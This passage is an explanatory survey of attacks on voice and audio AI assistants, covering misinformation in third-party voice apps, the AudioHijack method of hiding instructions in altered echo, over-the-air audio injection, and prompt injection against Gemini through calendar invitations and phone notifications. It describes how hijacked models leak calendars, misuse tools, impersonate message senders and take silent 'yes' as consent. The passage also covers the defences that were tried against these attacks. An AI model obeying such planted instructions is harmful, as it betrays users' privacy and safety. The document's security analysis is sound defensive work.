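An app could also mislead people without asking them for anything. *Misinformation in Third-party Voice Applications* (Bispham, Sattar and colleagues, 2023) looked for false or misleading answers in public apps. The researchers chose apps that offered "facts" because these seemed likely to contain misinformation and had simple conversations that a program could follow. They tried all 590 of these apps they had collected from Google's English-language store, and a random sample of 1,022 of the 5,796 Alexa apps with "facts" in the title.

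A chatbot held the conversations, and the researchers read the transcripts. They counted a statement as misinformation if it was potentially harmful and either demonstrably untrue or an opinion presented as fact. They found 17 cases among the 1,612 apps, nine on Google's platform and eight on Amazon's.

Four Google apps said the average Indian meal contained 100 calories. Two Alexa apps said chickenpox had been eradicated, and another said a vegetarian diet could reverse heart disease. Most of the false statements on Google's platform looked like mistakes, but the researchers thought one, about the right to education in Pakistan, might be connected to a known propaganda campaign.

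The 17 cases are about 1% of the apps tested, but this is not an estimate for voice apps in general. The sample covered only one kind of app, some of the Alexa apps did not open, and the chatbot sometimes ended a conversation early, so Bispham and colleagues consider their count a lower bound. But their definition was broad enough to include a quiz that marked "tech" as the correct answer to a question about the most interesting job, and an app that merely offered to keep users informed about genuine and fake news.

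In seven of the eight Alexa cases, the answer came from a different app from the one the researchers had requested. The researchers did not report how often Alexa opened the wrong app overall. But these cases show that a user could still ask for one source of information and hear a false answer from another, five years after Kumar and colleagues described the problem.

A listener might well attribute that answer to Amazon or Google. Bispham and colleagues point out that users often did not know they were talking to an outside app, and argue that a false health claim could seem more credible if it appeared to come from the assistant's maker. They did not test this, though other researchers have studied belief in spoken answers. News briefings had the same problem. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*,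 note that individual developers published unofficial briefings through Alexa, some based on sources of doubtful credibility.

### Marking an outside voice

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to signal when an outside app is speaking. Google's spoken introduction and sound were a reasonable attempt, but they failed because an app could play both. A signal is reliable only if the app's developer cannot reproduce it. A light controlled by the manufacturer could meet that condition, although the Echo's light showed only what the device was doing, not which app was talking. Many owners also ignored the light or could not see it from where they were.

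Assistants built on language models make it harder to mark which words come from outside. An older voice app supplied its own reply, so there was a clear point when it began speaking. A language model can read a web page or the output of an outside service, combine it with other material and write the reply itself. A false statement from outside may then reach the user in the assistant's own words, with no clear switch from one speaker to another. To show where the statement came from, the assistant would have to name its source for each claim, and a hijacked model could name the wrong one.

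## Instructions hidden in recordings: the AudioHijack experiments

Asking an audio language model about a recording that a stranger has altered may be enough to expose a user to an attack, whereas a malicious voice app could mislead only users who opened it. Chen and colleagues tested this with AudioHijack, a method of altering a recording so that a model gives a reply or takes an action that the attacker chose. The instruction is not spoken in the recording, so a user who plays it back will not hear it.

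In the earlier example of the recorded meeting, the attacker would alter the file before it reached the user. The attacker never sees the user's request, which might be for a summary, a translation or the names of the speakers. The file could also be a song, an online video or a voice message. Chen and colleagues also mention OpenClaw, an assistant that people run themselves and can connect to apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can fetch audio from messages and web pages automatically, so the user might not even choose the file.

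### How adversarial audio works

A computer stores a recording as a long list of numbers, and a model calculates its reply from them. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can work out how a tiny change to each number in the recording would affect the probability of a given reply. A program makes many small changes that together raise the probability of the reply the attacker wants, then recalculates and repeats the process many times.

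Much of the earlier work on adversarial audio tried to make speech recognisers produce wrong transcripts. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to PandaGPT, an open model that accepts text, images and sound and can answer questions about a recording. They altered one recording so that PandaGPT replied with a phishing message when asked to describe the sound. Another altered recording made it mention Italy in its answers.

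In the second attack, the altered sound made the model write that it would always follow a certain instruction. A chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each new answer, so the instruction became part of the model's input, and the model followed it. AudioHijack exploits the same tendency of a model to continue from its own words.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented only single examples. They set no limit on how much they changed a recording and did not try to hide the change. In the two-step attack, the user could also read the planted instruction in the first reply.

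Chen and colleagues overstate the case when they call this the only earlier study of its kind. Hou, He and colleagues tested five audio language models against malicious audio in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues used stealthy changes to audio to make Qwen2-Audio respond to a wake phrase or to a command to change a calendar event. AudioHijack's main advance was to combine a single altered recording that works whatever the user asks with a change that resembles ordinary echo.

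### One recording for many requests

AudioHijack looks for the altered recording *x* that has the lowest total cost:

cost(*x*) = average over requests *c* of L(M(*x*, *c*), *r*) + *a* × D(*x*, *e*) + *b* × A(*x*)

In the first term, M(*x*, *c*) is the model's response to the altered recording together with a request *c*, and *r* is the reply the attacker wants. L is large when the model is unlikely to give that reply and falls towards zero as the reply becomes certain. The program averages L over a set of practice requests, which favours changes to the recording that work for all of them.

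D measures how much the recording differs from *e*, a copy of the original with ordinary echo added. A is a penalty that applies when the model's attention to the recording is too low. The numbers *a* and *b* weight these two terms.

Chen and colleagues arrived at the attention penalty by studying attacks that failed. As a language model generates each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight that determines how much it influences the new one. These weights add up to one, so if the recording gets more, everything else gets less. When an altered recording failed on an unfamiliar request, they found that the request had usually drawn attention away from the recording.

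The researchers tested two remedies on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral. Recordings tuned to a single request produced the intended misbehaviour for only 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on its type. Recordings tuned to many requests did so more than 77% of the time for every type. Adding the attention penalty raised success by 11 to 33 percentage points for recordings tuned to a single request and by 1 to 14 points for those tuned to many.

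Forcing the model's attention towards the recording made the attack work better, which is reasonable evidence that the recording and the user's request compete for attention. But training the attack on many requests improved it more, and also increased attention to the recording without any explicit penalty.

The attacker always chooses text for the model to produce, even when the aim is an action. To trigger a tool call, that text can be the structured call itself. It can also be the start of a sentence agreeing to do something, so that the model naturally continues with a tool call. Either way, the software that runs the tool receives an ordinary call from the model.

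The changes were harder to calculate for models that use a codebook of audio units. A tiny change has no effect on such a model unless it changes which entry the sound matches, so the program has no way to calculate which direction to adjust the sound. Chen and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation of the matching step when calculating the changes.

### An echo instead of added noise

Adversarial audio is usually the original recording plus a faint noise. Controlling a long reply across many requests takes a stronger noise, which people may hear as hiss or electronic interference. AudioHijack instead changes the echo, the weaker, delayed copies of speech that bounce off a room's walls. The method starts with the echo of a real room and adjusts it from moment to moment until the model gives the attacker's chosen reply.

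A listener can therefore hear the change but is supposed to think it is natural. *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same lead author, developed this disguise for attacks on speech recognisers and similar systems. That study did test the disguise on people, and reported an equal error rate of 33%. At the point where the two error rates were equal, listeners accepted a third of the altered recordings and rejected a third of the genuine ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the disguise often worked, but people still detected it better than chance.

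Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack without human listeners, by calculating how much each altered recording differed from a reference. For speech, the signal was about 29 decibels stronger than the difference, or roughly 850 times as powerful. The better of two methods that added noise reached 22 decibels. But the reference for AudioHijack was a copy of the recording that already had ordinary echo, so the result shows only that the calculated echo was close to a natural one. A listener who knew the original might notice the added echo.

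AudioHijack averaged 3.16 out of about 4.5 on another measure, which estimates how good speech would sound to people. The better noise method averaged 2.23. AudioHijack clearly damaged the audio less, but its score was well short of perfect even when compared with the echoed copy.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, asked 18 people to judge altered voice commands and found that measures like these were a poor guide to what the listeners perceived. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes an attack designed to survive playback in a room and escape notice. Listeners nevertheless reported hearing noise 83% of the time, compared with 6% for clean recordings.

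Newer methods seem harder for listeners to notice. *Hearing Without Noticing?* used altered music to attack speech recognisers and voice assistants. Even when the researchers played the recordings aloud, 55.6% of 200 participants took them for harmless audio. This was over 20% better than existing methods, but a large minority still noticed something.

None of these studies used AudioHijack's recordings, so they do not show how often people would notice something wrong with them. The earlier listening test with 32 people does not show this either, because it concerned near-ultrasound. Someone who receives a slightly echoey meeting recording and has no original to compare it with may well suspect nothing, but nobody has measured this.

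### Results on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 audio language models with publicly available weights. They tried to produce six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear the recording, refusing the user's request, giving false information, passing on a harmful link, adopting an odd persona and misusing a tool. For each reply they wanted from a model, they altered a 15-second clip, then tested it with 100 typed and spoken requests that they had not used to make it.

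A trial counted as a success if the model did what the attacker intended. Average success rates ranged from 79% for emailing out the user's calendar to 96% for a web search. Both are forms of tool misuse, which the researchers tested on the three models that could use tools. The other five kinds of misbehaviour averaged 84% to 94%.

SpeechGPT was the exception, with attacks succeeding between 15% and 42% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. It matches sound to a codebook of only 1,000 units, while two other models of this type have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the small codebook gave their program too few ways to adjust the sound. The other 12 models included small models designed for phones and larger ones, so size alone offered little protection.

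For every type of misbehaviour except tool misuse, three other language models checked the replies to determine whether it had occurred. Such checks can be wrong, but there is little sign that they inflated the results. A simpler count of how often the exact chosen words appeared gave slightly higher averages, from 89% to 95%.

A more important limitation is that the researchers altered only one clip for each combination of model and chosen reply in these tests. The 100 requests show that a clip could work with different questions, but they are weaker evidence of how often a newly altered clip would work.

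The false statements were also easy to recognise. One was that scientists had proved the Earth was flat. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes corrected the false information after giving it. A false account of what people said in a meeting would be much harder for the user to spot, but the experiments did not include one.

To test whether the attack would weaken in longer recordings, such as those of meetings, Chen and colleagues altered only a 15-second stretch of clips lasting up to ten minutes. They used Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and tried to make it claim that it could not hear the audio. The success rate fell from 97% for one-minute clips to 58% for ten-minute clips. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clips raised it to 89%.

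This suggests that an attacker could hide the change in a small part of a long recording. But the researchers' hardware limited them to ten minutes, and they tested only a simple kind of misbehaviour. Links and tool calls depend on exact wording, and were more sensitive than other kinds of misbehaviour to shorter altered clips and more random replies.

### Emailing the user's calendar

In the most serious test, Chen and colleagues attempted a complete data leak. They gave three models tools for searching the web, downloading files, reading a calendar and sending email, then tried to make the models read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. This set-up had all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

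The leak required two tool calls, one to list the events and one to email them. The attacker had never seen the events and so could not write the second call in advance. Instead, the altered recording made the model begin its reply by agreeing to list the events and send them. The model then had to make both calls itself.

The attack succeeded in 95% of trials on Ultravox-v5, 83% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. The researchers split these rates into steps:

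| Model | Made the tool calls | Wrote them in a valid form | Ran them with the right tools and details | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox-v5 | 96% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 90% | 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 63% | 97% | 96% | 59% |

Each step's rate covers only the trials that passed the previous step, so the overall rate is the product of the three rates. For Voxtral-Mini, this is 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.59.

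Voxtral-Mini resisted almost entirely at the first step. It often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, which stopped the leak. If it had made the calls as often as Ultravox-v5, its overall rate would have been about 89%.

A user who had only asked about a recording might be surprised by a question about sending an email and refuse, but these trials had no users to test this. Voxtral-Mini's own tendency to ask for confirmation is also less dependable than an application that always requires it. In the remaining 59% of trials, the model sent the calendar without asking.

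### Attacks on commercial models

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the changes, and companies often keep the weights secret. But some also release open models that are identical or closely related to their commercial ones. Chen and colleagues prepared recordings on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent them to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offered as paid services.

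Two of these were the commercial counterparts of the open models. The third, Voxtral Small, processes sound the same way as Voxtral-Mini but has a different, much larger language model. The table shows how often each did what the attacker wanted.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming it could not hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
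| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Harmful link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Odd persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers selected 50 trials that had already succeeded on a local copy, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the open models. The 58% for tool misuse on Microsoft's model is the share of those 50 attacks that also worked on the commercial version.

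The local version of that model misused its tools in about 85% of trials on average. If the attempts that failed locally would also have failed on the commercial version, an attacker who did not select recordings in advance would have succeeded roughly half the time. But a real attacker could test recordings on a local copy and send only the ones that worked, so the selection is realistic in that respect.

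Each result comes from only 50 trials, so rates near 50% have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The difference between 58% and 65% for tool misuse therefore means little, but the drop for harmful links on Voxtral Small is large enough to be meaningful. An attack meant to cause a refusal can succeed with many different wordings, but a link is useless to the attacker if one character is wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore say it is hard to make a different model produce an exact link.

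The results also provide little evidence about assistants whose makers release no closely related model. Recordings made for one model still worked poorly on others, especially those from a different family. The researchers did not attack ChatGPT's voice mode or Gemini Live. The commercial models they attacked were real services, but the researchers supplied their own tool definitions and did not attack a finished assistant connected to somebody's inbox.

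### Press accounts of hijacked smart speakers

Some of the wide press coverage of AudioHijack described a different attack. The website Futurism asked readers to imagine "inaudible sounds" in a YouTube video or podcast playing in the background, hijacking a smart speaker and giving criminals access to photos and bank accounts. It said the researchers had shown that exactly this was possible.

Chen and colleagues fed the recordings to models as files and used a programming interface to send them to the commercial services. They did not play the recordings through a loudspeaker or test a smart speaker, and they list integrated platforms and real devices as future work. A background video would also have to reach the assistant while it was listening, whereas in AudioHijack's main scenario the user has given the assistant the recording.

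Playing the sound aloud could weaken the attack, since the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone would all change a carefully calculated signal. AdvReverb's echoes worked over the air on older speech systems, so it may be possible to overcome this problem. It is also unclear how well AudioHijack would work after video sites and messaging apps compress the files.

The word "inaudible" added to the confusion. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* uses it in the headline but correctly explains that the method disguises the changes as natural echo. *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, refers to malicious frequencies that the human ear cannot register. That description fits ultrasonic attacks such as *DolphinAttack*, but AudioHijack uses ordinary audible sound.

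The researchers also scored the models' written output, even though many of the models can speak. An attack counted as a success if the model wrote a harmful link, whether or not a person could have used it. In a spoken conversation, the user would have to hear the address correctly and type it in, or open it on a screen. The researchers did not test how a text-to-speech component would read the link or whether a listener would follow it.

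In a statement to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Futurism quoted, Microsoft said it appreciated the work but that the study had used controlled, direct interactions with the model. It said that in practice models are often part of larger applications, and that it offers developers tools and guidance for adding further protection. Mistral did not reply to the magazine. The researchers had told both companies about the weakness before publishing.

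Microsoft was right that the study did not test a complete application. An application could block outgoing email or require confirmation, which would stop the calendar leak even if the recording hijacked the model. But this leaves protection to each developer. In the quoted statement, Microsoft did not dispute that its own model had followed the altered recordings, and it named no measure that would stop them.

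### A later attack through the air

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published two months after the press coverage, comes closer to the scenario of a nearby loudspeaker. The researchers mixed a spoken instruction with the user's own speech instead of calculating an echo. They disguised the instruction in ten ways, including ultrasound, distortion, faster speech and a foreign language. These attacks did not require access to the model's weights.

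The researchers tested 11 models in a simulated environment with tools. Averaged over the ten disguises, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's instruction most often, in 69% of trials, compared with an average of 49% for all 11 models. Whispered instructions succeeded 6% of the time overall, while ultrasonic ones modelled on *DolphinAttack* succeeded 82% of the time.

Stronger models did not appear to be safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, 27%, but without an attack it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. The weaker model's resistance may therefore have come partly from failing to understand the hidden instructions.

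Liu and colleagues also attacked a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while 20 volunteers used its assistant. The ultrasonic attacks got the phone to act about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. People often noticed the foreign-language and dialect attacks but did not understand what the voice was saying. In a separate demonstration, the phone texted the attacker a link to the user's live location while the user was asking about the weather and a travel route.

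This is stronger evidence than AudioHijack provides that an outsider can hijack a finished product through the air, but it does not show that AudioHijack's altered recordings would work in the same way. All the volunteers came from the researchers' laboratory, and the ultrasonic attack used laboratory equipment like that in *DolphinAttack*. In the physical tests, the average success rate fell from 69% when the attacker's speaker faced the device to 28% when the speaker was at a right angle.

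### Warnings and self-checking

The simplest defence Chen and colleagues tried against AudioHijack was adding a warning to the model's standing instructions. They explained that recordings could contain hidden instructions, gave an example of a normal answer and a hijacked one, and told the model to ignore anything malicious. On Voxtral-Mini, the warning reduced the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for refusals and harmful links.

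The warning's weak effect makes sense if a calculated sound drives the model towards the attacker's reply. The model can have a clear description of the attack in its instructions and still continue with the most probable words. The researchers had also prepared the recordings for a model without the warning. An attacker who expected a warning could include it in the practice requests and might succeed more often.

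In a second defence, the model compared its reply with the user's request and reported whether the reply seemed to follow someone else's instructions. This defence caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies.

If an assistant processed 1,000 recordings and ten were malicious, self-checking at these rates would catch about three of the ten and flag about 40 harmless ones. Someone reviewing the warnings would mostly see false alarms, and about seven attacks would get through.

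Self-checking was better at recognising overtly malicious replies. It almost never caught attacks that produced a refusal or a claim that the audio was inaudible, because assistants sometimes give these replies when they are not under attack. Because the check looked for suspicious answers, an attacker could avoid it by choosing a reply that fitted the request.

### Looking for traces in the sound or the model

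Other defences tried to detect adversarial recordings. The changes AudioHijack makes depend on fine detail, so disturbing the recording might change the model's response more than it would for ordinary audio. Chen and colleagues hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. When the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, each was between 21% and 36%, depending on how much of the audio they hid.

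They also tried distorting the sound, for example by filtering it or changing its sampling rate, an approach taken from a defence for speech recognisers. It did little better than chance, possibly because the echo survived the distortions.

The best detector was a simple classifier trained to recognise hijacking from the model's attention weights. A hijacked model gave unusually high weight to the recording and little to the user's request. The classifier caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were malicious. Unlike self-checking, this method did not depend on whether the reply looked suspicious.

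The researchers then considered an attacker who knew about the detector and altered the recording to draw the model's attention less strongly. The detector caught 69% of these attacks, down from 93%. The attack's success rate also fell, but by no more than ten percentage points.

Attention inspection also requires access to the model's internals. The company that runs the model can provide this access, but a developer who sends recordings to someone else's service usually cannot see the model's weights or attention. The developer could still check the model's attempted actions and, for example, block it from sending an email when the user has only asked for a summary.

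## Links that Gemini showed but did not read aloud

An attacker can hijack a voice assistant without altering a recording if the assistant also reads text that strangers can send. Google's Gemini reads calendar invitations, emails and phone notifications when a user asks about them, and researchers have hijacked it through all three. In one of these attacks, Gemini asked one question aloud and showed another on the screen, then treated the user's "yes" as an answer to the one on the screen.

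### Instructions in a calendar invitation

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini's website, its phone app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. The attacker needed only an ordinary laptop and the victim's email address, and sent a calendar invitation with instructions written in its title. Only when the victim asked something like "what are my next events?" did Gemini fetch the titles, which brought the instructions into the conversation along with the real appointments. The paper calls this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to do something, but only something people do several times a day.

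Gemini's main model plans each task and passes the parts to agents, programs that each handle one service, such as Calendar or the smart-home system Google Home. Only the main model can start an agent, which should have limited the damage, because text in the calendar could not start the Google Home agent directly. But the calendar agent had to report the event titles to the main model, which therefore received the attacker's instructions too. The instructions told Gemini to wait until the user next said something like "thanks" before acting, so that the action seemed to follow from the user's own words. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger first demonstrated this kind of delay against Gemini in February 2024.

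Wired describes demonstrations in which the lights in a Tel Aviv flat went out, the shutters rolled up and the boiler came on. Other attacks deleted an appointment, recommended an investment with a link, and made Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. On Android phones, where Gemini can open other apps, the researchers started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. They also made Gemini put the titles of six meetings into a web address and open it, which sent the titles to a server that recorded the request. Opening a web address also revealed the phone's rough location.

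Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of 14 harms, then estimated how far a set of defences they proposed would reduce it.

| Risk without defences | Harms | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, leaking emails, a worm that spreads by email | Medium |
| Very high | Leaking meeting details, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | Low |
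| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | False information | Very low |

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. The researchers measured impact by the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. They measured likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, for the equipment, skill, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user involvement that an attack requires. As they describe it, a typical attack scores (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely".

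These scores measure how easy an attack is to attempt rather than how often it works, and the paper gives no success rates for its demonstrations. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that a question about the calendar was not guaranteed to set off the attack. The researchers did not demonstrate all 14 harms themselves. They relied on earlier work by Rehberger for the false information saved to Gemini's memory, and they extrapolated the worm from the email leak.

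According to the paper's summary, 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list has 10 of 14, or 71%. The researchers seem to have counted the video call twice because they launched it from both an invitation and an email. The low rating for false information is more misleading, because they scored only its effect on the user's state of mind and not what could happen if the user believed a false answer and acted on it.

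### Google's first fixes

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June, describes five defences in addition to training the model itself to resist attacks:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out.
- Reminders placed around the material tell the model to keep to the user's task.
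- A link filter removes suspicious addresses from Gemini's replies.
- Gemini asks for confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting an event.
- A notice tells the user when one of the defences has blocked something.

Nassi and colleagues say these measures were either not in place or ineffective when they ran their attacks. Google said in a statement printed in the paper that it had since rerun the original attacks and many variations and confirmed that the defences worked, but it gave no figures.

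According to a Google help page, Gemini displays notices such as one explaining that it excluded some content for security reasons. Someone using Gemini by voice while driving would miss this notice unless Gemini also read it aloud.

Google and the researchers disagreed about how realistic the attacks were. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told Wired that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". He also said the researchers had changed the default setting for who could add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of their attacks had used the subject of an email or the title of a document instead. If Wen was right about the setting, strangers could have reached fewer people through the calendar than the paper implies. But a stricter setting does little to stop a colleague, a former friend or a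 spouse, and the paper names people like these among the likely attackers.

Nassi and colleagues expected that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and several months to get past their proposed defences. Google's defences partly overlapped with these. Or Yair, one of the three researchers, soon found a way past Google's defences using trial and error and carefully worded messages.

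### Messages that nobody sent

Yair works for SafeBreach, which sells security products. He described the new attacks in the company's *Gemini’s Secret Affair*, published on 3 June 2026. The attacks exploited a feature that let Gemini read a phone's notifications aloud. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that Gemini offered this feature only on Android.

An attacker could send the instructions by text message, WhatsApp, Slack or any other app that produced a notification. The victim did not have to open the message or install anything. The attack began when the victim asked Gemini to read their notifications, which sent the attacker's text to the model along with other people's messages.

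At this point the attacker could already make Gemini give a false answer. In SafeBreach's example, Gemini announces a fake WhatsApp message in which the user's manager asks the user to upload research documents to a shared folder. The attacker did not need to know the manager's name, because they could instruct Gemini to attribute the message to the first real sender it found among the notifications. The same text could therefore work against many people.

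Gemini replaced the scammer's name with that of someone the user knew, so the user no longer had the scammer's own name or number as a reason for suspicion. The original message was still in the notification list, where the user could have noticed the discrepancy. SafeBreach points out that people are more likely to use the spoken version when they can't read the list, for example while driving.

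An attacker could also make Gemini announce a fake error and offer a link to "refresh". The user would have to pick up the phone and tap the link, which must still get past Google's filter. The invented request from a manager needs no link, since the user might carry it out later on another computer.

SafeBreach says a victim would be "highly likely to comply" with a false message that Gemini read aloud. Its demonstrations show only that Gemini would read such a message. Compliance would presumably depend on the request, and SafeBreach reports no test with people unaware of the attack.

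### A "yes" to a question the user did not hear

Yair also tried to make Gemini take actions, as it had in the calendar study, but Google had blocked the delayed instructions that made those attacks work. Gemini refused every hidden instruction to open a window the next time the user said "yes" or "thanks", though SafeBreach does not say how many times Yair tried.

Gemini did open the window if it had first asked, "Do you want to open the window?" and the user had said yes. This worked even when the attacker's message had made Gemini ask the question. Yair inferred from Gemini's behavior that Google's check tested whether the user's reply made sense as permission, given Gemini's last output. Google has not published how the check worked.

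A check of this kind is reasonable, because "yes" means nothing without the question before it. Its weakness was that it apparently used Gemini's written text, while a user who was not looking at the screen knew only what the phone had said aloud.

A link usually has visible words and a web address behind them. Gemini's text-to-speech component skipped both. Skipping the address makes sense, since few people want to hear a long string of letters and symbols. But because the component also skipped the visible words, an attacker could put a question there that Gemini would show on the screen without reading it aloud. The silent voice apps of 2019 had also relied on output that the speaker did not pronounce.

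The table shows how this worked in SafeBreach's window example, first with a question in English and then with the same question in Chinese.

| What the user heard | What the screen showed | What the check apparently accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I had an error, are you there?" | A link with the words "Do you want to open the window?" | "Yes" as permission to open the window |
| An ordinary question in English | A link with the window question in Chinese | "Yes" as permission to open the window |

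SafeBreach calls this method "Fake Context Alignment" because the user's "yes" fits both the conversation the user thinks they are having and the different one that the security check processes.

Yair also tried the Chinese question without a link. Gemini spoke it aloud, followed by an English question about whether that was all the user needed. SafeBreach expected people to mistake the Chinese for a glitch and answer the English question. But users might well notice the Chinese, as volunteers often did in the foreign-language attacks on the Doubao phone. When the Chinese question was inside a link, Gemini did not read it aloud, and a user who glanced at the screen might still not understand it.

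Speech also helped the attacker because Gemini opened the microphone after asking a question and waited for an answer. A person can ignore a question on a screen, but it is natural to reply when a voice asks whether you are still there, and the reply will usually be "yes".

Recognising the owner's voice might have stopped the recorded "yes" in *Alexa versus Alexa*, but it would not have helped here because the owner really did say the word. Requiring a confirmation before every risky action would not have been enough either, because the attack obtained one from the owner. A check based on the words the phone actually spoke would have caught the links, but it could have missed the spoken Chinese question, which the user heard but did not understand.

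### Changes that outlasted the conversation

SafeBreach says this method let Yair control windows, lights and a boiler again. It also worked on Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled tasks, where the calendar attacks had failed. SafeBreach suspects that Google protected these two features more strictly, but Gemini made the changes once the user seemed to have agreed to them.

In one demonstration, Gemini silently asked whether it should remember the user's name as "Danny". The user heard a different question, whether that was all they needed, and said yes, so Gemini saved the false name. SafeBreach says the memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a false fact planted through a phone could also affect Gemini on a computer, tablet or smart speaker. A wrong name does little harm, and the user would probably notice it. A less obvious false fact could mislead them for longer, though SafeBreach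 did not demonstrate one.

In another demonstration, Gemini scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. An attacker could then keep sending Gemini new instructions, because it would read new messages each evening without the user asking. The task did not itself send the messages to anyone.

### Why a safe web address can still lead somewhere harmful

To start a video call, Yair had to make Gemini open a web address. By then Google had begun checking addresses against Safe Browsing, its database of dangerous websites. SafeBreach found that Gemini refused to open sites that the database marked as unsafe or did not recognise. Gemini also seemed to refuse addresses on approved sites if they had extra data attached, which would make it harder to leak private information through the address.

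Websites often redirect visitors to another address, for example when a page has moved. A security check that examines only the first address can miss a destination it would have rejected. In SafeBreach's demonstration, Gemini opened an address on a site rated safe, which redirected the phone to a link that opened Zoom. The phone joined a meeting and streamed video without asking the user for confirmation.

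According to SafeBreach, Google's database automatically classifies a site as safe after it has shown harmless pages for a while. Its owner could then change the pages or add a redirect. The demonstration did not test whether this would work. Yair had set the phone to connect to a local server whenever it looked for safebreach.com, and the company says its real website never redirected to Zoom. The result shows that Gemini would follow a redirect from an approved name, but not how easily an attacker could get a site approved and keep it approved once the redirect was in place.

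OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) independently supports the general point about redirects, giving them as one reason why a list of trusted sites is not enough. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is already in an index of public web pages, which it compiles without access to users' conversations. A newly made address containing the titles of someone's meetings should not be in that index. If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user before opening it.

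OpenAI says this safeguard is meant to stop private data leaking through the address itself, and does not guarantee that the page is honest or free of harmful instructions. A public page can be a phishing page. The warning also appears on screen, with the address for the user to check. A driver could not safely read it, and would find it hard to judge a long address read aloud.

Reading out every address would therefore help voice users very little. But an assistant could tell the user that its reply contains a link and read out the link's visible words. In the window example, the user would then have heard the hidden question before answering.

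### The November fix and later attacks

SafeBreach reported the flaws to Google on 17 August 2025. SafeBreach says Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to Google's content classifier had mitigated the malicious notifications and the delayed actions. The Hacker News reports that Google made the change on its own servers, so users did not have to update anything, and that there is no evidence of anyone using the technique in a real attack.

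Google's willingness to change Gemini is good evidence that the flaws were real, even though SafeBreach has a commercial interest in making such attacks look serious. There is much less evidence of how reliably the attacks worked. SafeBreach published videos of successful attacks but no overall success rates, so readers can't tell whether the window opened almost every time or only after many attempts. The Hacker News and SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* report SafeBreach's findings without adding a separate test.

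The fix, a content classifier, tries to catch the malicious message before the model acts on it. SafeBreach mentions no change to the way Gemini read links aloud or to the check that matched the user's "yes" with a question. If Google left those as they were, a message that got past the classifier might work in the same way. Google does not appear to have published an account of the fix, and no outside researcher seems to have tested it.

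A classifier may not keep blocking attacks indefinitely. SecurityWeek reports that when attackers adapted to the defences of an earlier model, Gemini 2.0, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases. This does not show how well the November classifier would perform, because Google has changed both the model and its defences. But Yair had adapted to Google's first fixes in much the same way.

In January 2026, Miggo Security described another attack on Gemini through calendar invitations. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* explains that when the user asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new event. On many company calendars, the attacker could read that event. Gemini did not have to visit a web address, so a link check would not have stopped the leak. Miggo says the flaw has since been fixed, though it is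 unclear whether it was still present after Google's November changes. SC Media reported a similar leak through invitations, emails and documents in Google's Gemini product for businesses.
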